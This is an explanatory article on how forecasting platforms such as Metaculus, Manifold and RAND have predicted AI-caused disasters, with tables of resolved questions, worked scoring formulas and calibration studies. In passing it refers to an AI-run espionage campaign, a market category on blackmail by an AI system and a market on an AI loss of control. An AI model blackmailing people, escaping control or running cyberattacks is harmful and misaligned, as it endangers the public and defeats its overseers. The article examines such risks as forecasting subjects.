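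An AI forecast can go out of date too. FutureSearch's explanation describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 as the most significant AI-run cyber incident so far, and does not mention the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Updating a forecast also costs money. Correcting Yoae's market would have earned less than one cent, so a forecasting program that cost five cents to run would have lost money even if it was right. Metaculus leaves bots out of its default community prediction, so a better AI forecast would not change the 80% unless human forecasters read it and updated their own.

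## How earlier questions resolved and what that proves

At least four questions about AI incidents have resolved, all as No. Three were on Metaculus and covered the period before 2025. The first, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), required wide agreement that an AI cyberattack had caused the disaster. The second, *Will a stock exchange halt trading for >24 hours* (2023), required wide agreement that AI had caused the halt. The third was about a major cyberattack that used large language models in some important way.

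The CrowdStrike outage fell within all three periods and was expensive enough for the infrastructure question, but it was not an AI attack.

The fourth question had a much lower threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries up to 1 July 2026. An outage of two hours or a loss of $1 million could have been enough. But a government, a security firm or a similar body had to attribute the attack to a state by the same date. Attacks by criminals didn't count, nor did espionage that disrupted nothing.

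Three Manifold markets about 2025 have also expired, but their last stored copies were made before the markets were resolved. In Eterevsky's market, the answer for the end of 2025 had fallen to 8% by October. The most likely result is No, or N/A if Eterevsky found a borderline case.

Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* resolves according to how Rob Toews, the investor who made that prediction, grades it in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025). Toews is willing to mark his own predictions wrong, as he did with his prediction that Meta would charge for its Llama models. Still, a Yes would mainly show what he considers a real incident.

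| Question | Platform | Forecasters or traders | Earlier probability | Last probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster from an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | Metaculus | 84 | About 3% on average | 0.5% | No |
| Stock exchange halted for over 24 hours by AI, before 2025 | Metaculus | 73 | Not in the copy | 0.3% | No |
| Major cyberattack using language models, before 2025 | Metaculus | 132 | Not in the copy | 0.4% | No |
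| State-backed AI attack disrupts infrastructure, before July 2026 | RAND | 67 | Not in the archive | 4% | No |
| $1 billion or 100 deaths, by the end of 2025 | Manifold (Eterevsky) | 71 | 15% in April 2025 | 8% in October 2025 | No ruling in the copy |
| First "real" AI safety incident, 2025 | Manifold | 18 | 48% in April 2025 | 40% in October 2025 | No ruling in the copy |
| Thirteen types of AI incident, 2025 | Manifold | 27 | 33% to 77% in May 2025 | Same copy | No ruling in the copy |

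The last row would make the best test of calibration. Manifold's prices for the 13 types, from deadly crashes to blackmail by an AI system, add up to 6.85, so if the traders were well calibrated, about seven should have happened. A result of two or twelve would be much stronger evidence about their judgement than a single No on an event that everyone thought unlikely.

### Why a final 0.5% is weak evidence

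A forecast made just before a deadline mostly reflects the fact that nothing has happened yet. Suppose a forecaster believed that AI cyberattacks had a 50% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster in any given year. With one day left and no disaster yet, she should enter 1 − 0.5^(1/365), or about 0.2%. Her final forecast would be lower than the crowd's 0.5%, even though she thought the chance of a disaster was 50% a year.

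What forecasters thought earlier is more informative, and the crowd's score on the infrastructure question makes it possible to estimate this. Metaculus gave the community prediction a baseline score of 95.1. The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat 50%, and for a yes/no question Metaculus defines it as

*S* = 100 × (log₂ *P* + 1),

where *P* is the probability given to the outcome that actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The formula reproduces Metaculus's own examples, since 80% on the correct outcome gives 100 × (−0.32 + 1), or 68.

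Setting *S* to 95.1 gives *P* = 2^(−0.049), or 96.7% for No. The crowd's average probability for Yes was therefore about 3.3%, nearly seven times its final 0.5%. The average is over time, because Metaculus scores a forecast for every moment it stands between the question's opening and its scheduled close. It is a geometric average of the probabilities for No, which is almost the same as an ordinary average at these values. If the forecast fell in a straight line to 0.5%, it started at about 6%.

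The estimate makes the crowd look slightly less confident in No than it was, because time before the first forecast counts as a score of zero. The question dschwarz and will_aldred wrote was open for 588 days, so each day before the first forecast would lower the estimate by only about 0.1 points.

A high score on this question required no knowledge of AI or cyberattacks. A forecaster who entered 3.3% on the first day and never changed it would have matched the crowd's 95.1, and one who entered 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows, would have scored 99.9. Both scores are far above 17, the median that Metaculus reported for all binary questions in November 2023.

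The crowd also has a peer score, which compares its forecast with those of individual users:

peer score = 100 × (ln *P* − ln *G*),

where *G* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to the actual outcome. The community prediction's peer score was 13.3. If its typical *P* was 96.7%, *G* was 0.967 × e^(−0.133), or about 85%. By this measure, individual forecasters gave Yes about 15%, several times as much as the community prediction did.

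The typical forecaster wasn't necessarily at 15%, because a few very wrong forecasts can lower a geometric mean a lot. *G* would have been about the same if 15% of the forecasters had entered 60% and everyone else 3%. The median didn't reflect a minority who took the danger seriously, and that minority was wrong on this question. Metaculus says the community prediction usually has a positive peer score, since an aggregate tends to beat most of the people in it.

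### The copy on Manifold

A Manifold user copied the infrastructure question, including its background text, which lists three ordinary cyberattacks from 2021 and 2022 and notes that nobody had directly attributed such an attack to AI. The stored copy of the Manifold market has no price, but Manifold lists the top five traders' profits as Ṁ56, Ṁ49, Ṁ14, Ṁ11 and Ṁ7.

These profits give some indication of the price. Assuming the copy resolved No like the original, a trader who bought No with Yes at 3% would have gained about 3%, so he would have had to bet around Ṁ1,800 to make Ṁ56. With Yes at 30%, a bet of Ṁ131 would have been enough. People usually bet little on AI disasters, so the price was probably well above Metaculus's 3% at some point. This is a guess, because a trader could also have made the money by buying and selling before the question resolved. If it is right, the two crowds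 disagreed considerably about the same event, and Metaculus was closer to the outcome.

### What three No results can tell us

The results for the three Metaculus events barely help distinguish a true chance of 3% for each event from one of 0.1%. That thirtyfold difference in risk matters a great deal to an insurer or a regulator.

| True chance of each event | Chance of three No results |
|---|---|
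| 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 3% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 72.9% |
| 30% | 34.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

Three No results are 1.09 times as likely if each question had a 0.1% chance of resolving Yes as if each had a 3% chance. Someone who began with even odds between the two would now give 52% to the lower risk and 48% to the higher. Including the RAND question, if it had the same risk, would raise the ratio to 1.13. About 100 independent questions would all have to resolve No to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1, whereas one Yes would favour the higher risk by 30 to 1.

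By the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, three No results rule out only a chance of Yes above 63% per question. That figure assumes the results were independent, but they weren't. The three questions covered mostly the same months and the same generation of AI models, and an AI attack that shut down a stock exchange could have resolved more than one of them as Yes, so the results are probably weaker evidence than three independent trials would be.

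The same quiet period is also evidence about Metaculus question 7814, which is still open. Its forecast of 75% in January 2025 implied a yearly risk of about 18%. If that had been the risk from May 2023 to the end of 2024, the chance of no disaster in those 19 months would have been 73%. With a risk of 5% a year, it would have been 92%. The absence of a disaster was therefore about 1.3 times as likely under the lower risk, which should make a forecaster slightly less worried.

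### How well calibrated the platforms are

Few questions about AI incidents have resolved, so the case for trusting these crowds rests mainly on their record on other topics. Most published comparisons use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better.

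| Sample | Size | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site's overall figure, as quoted in *Manifold Markets isn't very good* | Not stated | 0.111 | 0.168 |
| Manifold's own page, January 2026 | 90,000 trades | | 0.174 |
| Questions that were on both sites | 64 questions | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| AI questions on Metaculus, 2023 | 64 questions | 0.207 | |
| AI markets on Manifold, three days after opening | 4,215 markets | | 0.181 |
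| AI safety markets on Manifold, three days after opening | 464 markets | | 0.164 |

The overall figures depend on which questions and dates they include. A reader of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* noticed that the figure on Metaculus's track-record page had changed from 0.126 to 0.092 for what should have been roughly the same questions.

The fairest comparison between the sites uses identical questions. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* found that Metaculus did better on 48 of 64, although the sample was not random and Metaculus had many more forecasters on average. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports that in one forecasting contest Manifold did worse than a plain average of predictions from the same number of people. It also finds that Manifold gives too high a probability to events that don't happen.

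Metaculus has a worse record on AI questions than it does overall. In 2023, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus analysed all 64 of its resolved yes/no questions on AI, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The community prediction scored 0.207. Critics had called the site's performance on such questions "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 from a smaller subset.

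The three analysts replied that even a perfect forecaster gets a poor score on a hard question. If the true chance of an event is 40%, the best forecast is 40%, and its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time. The actual crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a quantity or a date, with an average error score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated all values as equally likely.

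That is a good defence against the charge of guessing, but Metaculus concedes that it cannot show the crowd is well calibrated on AI, only that the data don't prove otherwise. If the 64 questions were spread evenly over ten bands of probability, each band would hold about six. A perfectly calibrated crowd that gave six events an 80% chance would still see three or fewer of them happen about 10% of the time. A sample this small therefore makes it hard to detect a crowd whose 80% forecasts come true only half the time.

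Manifold has far more AI markets. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) compares prices with outcomes at three stages of each market's life. Early prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average, and the excess shrank to 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point three days before resolution. To allow for differences in difficulty, it uses a skill score,

skill = 1 − Brier/(*b*(1 − *b*)),

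where *b* is the share of markets in the group that resolved Yes. A score of 0 means that prices did no better than giving every market in the group that share as its probability.

| Manifold topic | Resolved Yes | Skill after three days | Skill at midpoint | Skill three days before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| AI safety | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |

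AI safety markets have a better early Brier score than AI markets in general, but less skill. Their score is better only because fewer of them resolve Yes, which makes them easier to score well on. For the same reason, a crowd can get an excellent score on questions about AI disasters just by giving them all low probabilities.

The study's results are provisional. A reader pointed out that it had excluded short-lived markets and those with fewer than three traders, though nobody could have known which markets these would be when the early prices were set. The author accepted the criticism and planned to hide the post. The 8-point excess also partly reflects 6,082 markets about people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16% resolved Yes. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 8 points from the price of an AI-disaster market.

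### Does the record carry over to AI disasters?

There is reason to think some of it does, because many of the same people forecast both kinds of question under the same scoring rules, and the skills overlap. Someone who has learned to look up how often similar events happen, and to lower her forecast as a deadline approaches, can do the same when forecasting an AI accident.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts of AI benchmark results for 2025 were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, so their fears evidently did not stop them from judging the technology's progress. But benchmark scores follow trends that a forecaster can extend by a year, and there is no such trend for billion-dollar accidents.

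The Brier score barely distinguishes good from bad forecasts of **rare events**. If an event has a true chance of 3%, a forecaster who says 3% can expect a score of 0.0291, and one who says 0.1%, understating the risk by a factor of 30, can expect 0.0299. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because they are more sensitive below 10% and above 90%. If the event happened on the last day, the first forecaster's baseline score would be about −406 and the second's about −897. That difference appears only when a disaster happens, so even with logarithmic scores, nobody can yet tell who is overconfident.

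Disputed events are mostly missing from the track record. The Manifold study leaves out markets that resolved N/A, and *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* uses only Metaculus questions that resolved unambiguously. Good calibration on elections and product launches, where the outcome is usually clear, doesn't show that forecasters can predict how an administrator will define negligence.

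**Forecasts of long-dated events** have the least support from the track record. The Manifold study found that when a market had a year to run, prices a few days after opening carried essentially no information beyond the base rate. Prices improved greatly as the end approached, which helps someone reading a market near its close but not someone reading a price for 2040. The longest resolved AI-incident question ran for 19 months, while question 7814 stays open until the end of 2031.

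Manifold's own figures also give little weight to neglected markets. Its *Calibration* page samples individual trades, and only from markets with 15 or more traders. If nobody trades in a market for nine months, its price doesn't affect the site's score during that time, however wrong it is. Of the five AI-disaster markets whose trading totals appeared earlier, only Eterevsky's and waterlilly's have enough traders to qualify. They are also the only two with at least Ṁ350 in total trading, the minimum suggested in the Manifold study.

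The four resolved questions ended at 4% or less, and the infrastructure question averaged about 3%, so they test whether a crowd can recognise an unlikely event. Question 7814, one of the open questions that people quote, stood at 80% in October 2025. The resolved questions don't show whether AI disasters forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time.

The next result should come from waterlilly's market on a $100 million loss of control, which expires on 31 December 2026. Manifold had it at 25% in May. A No would only slightly favour a sceptic's estimate of 5% over the market's 25%, because it is about 1.3 times as likely if the sceptic is right. A Yes would be stronger evidence for the 25%, under which it is five times as likely, provided that traders agreed with the ruling.
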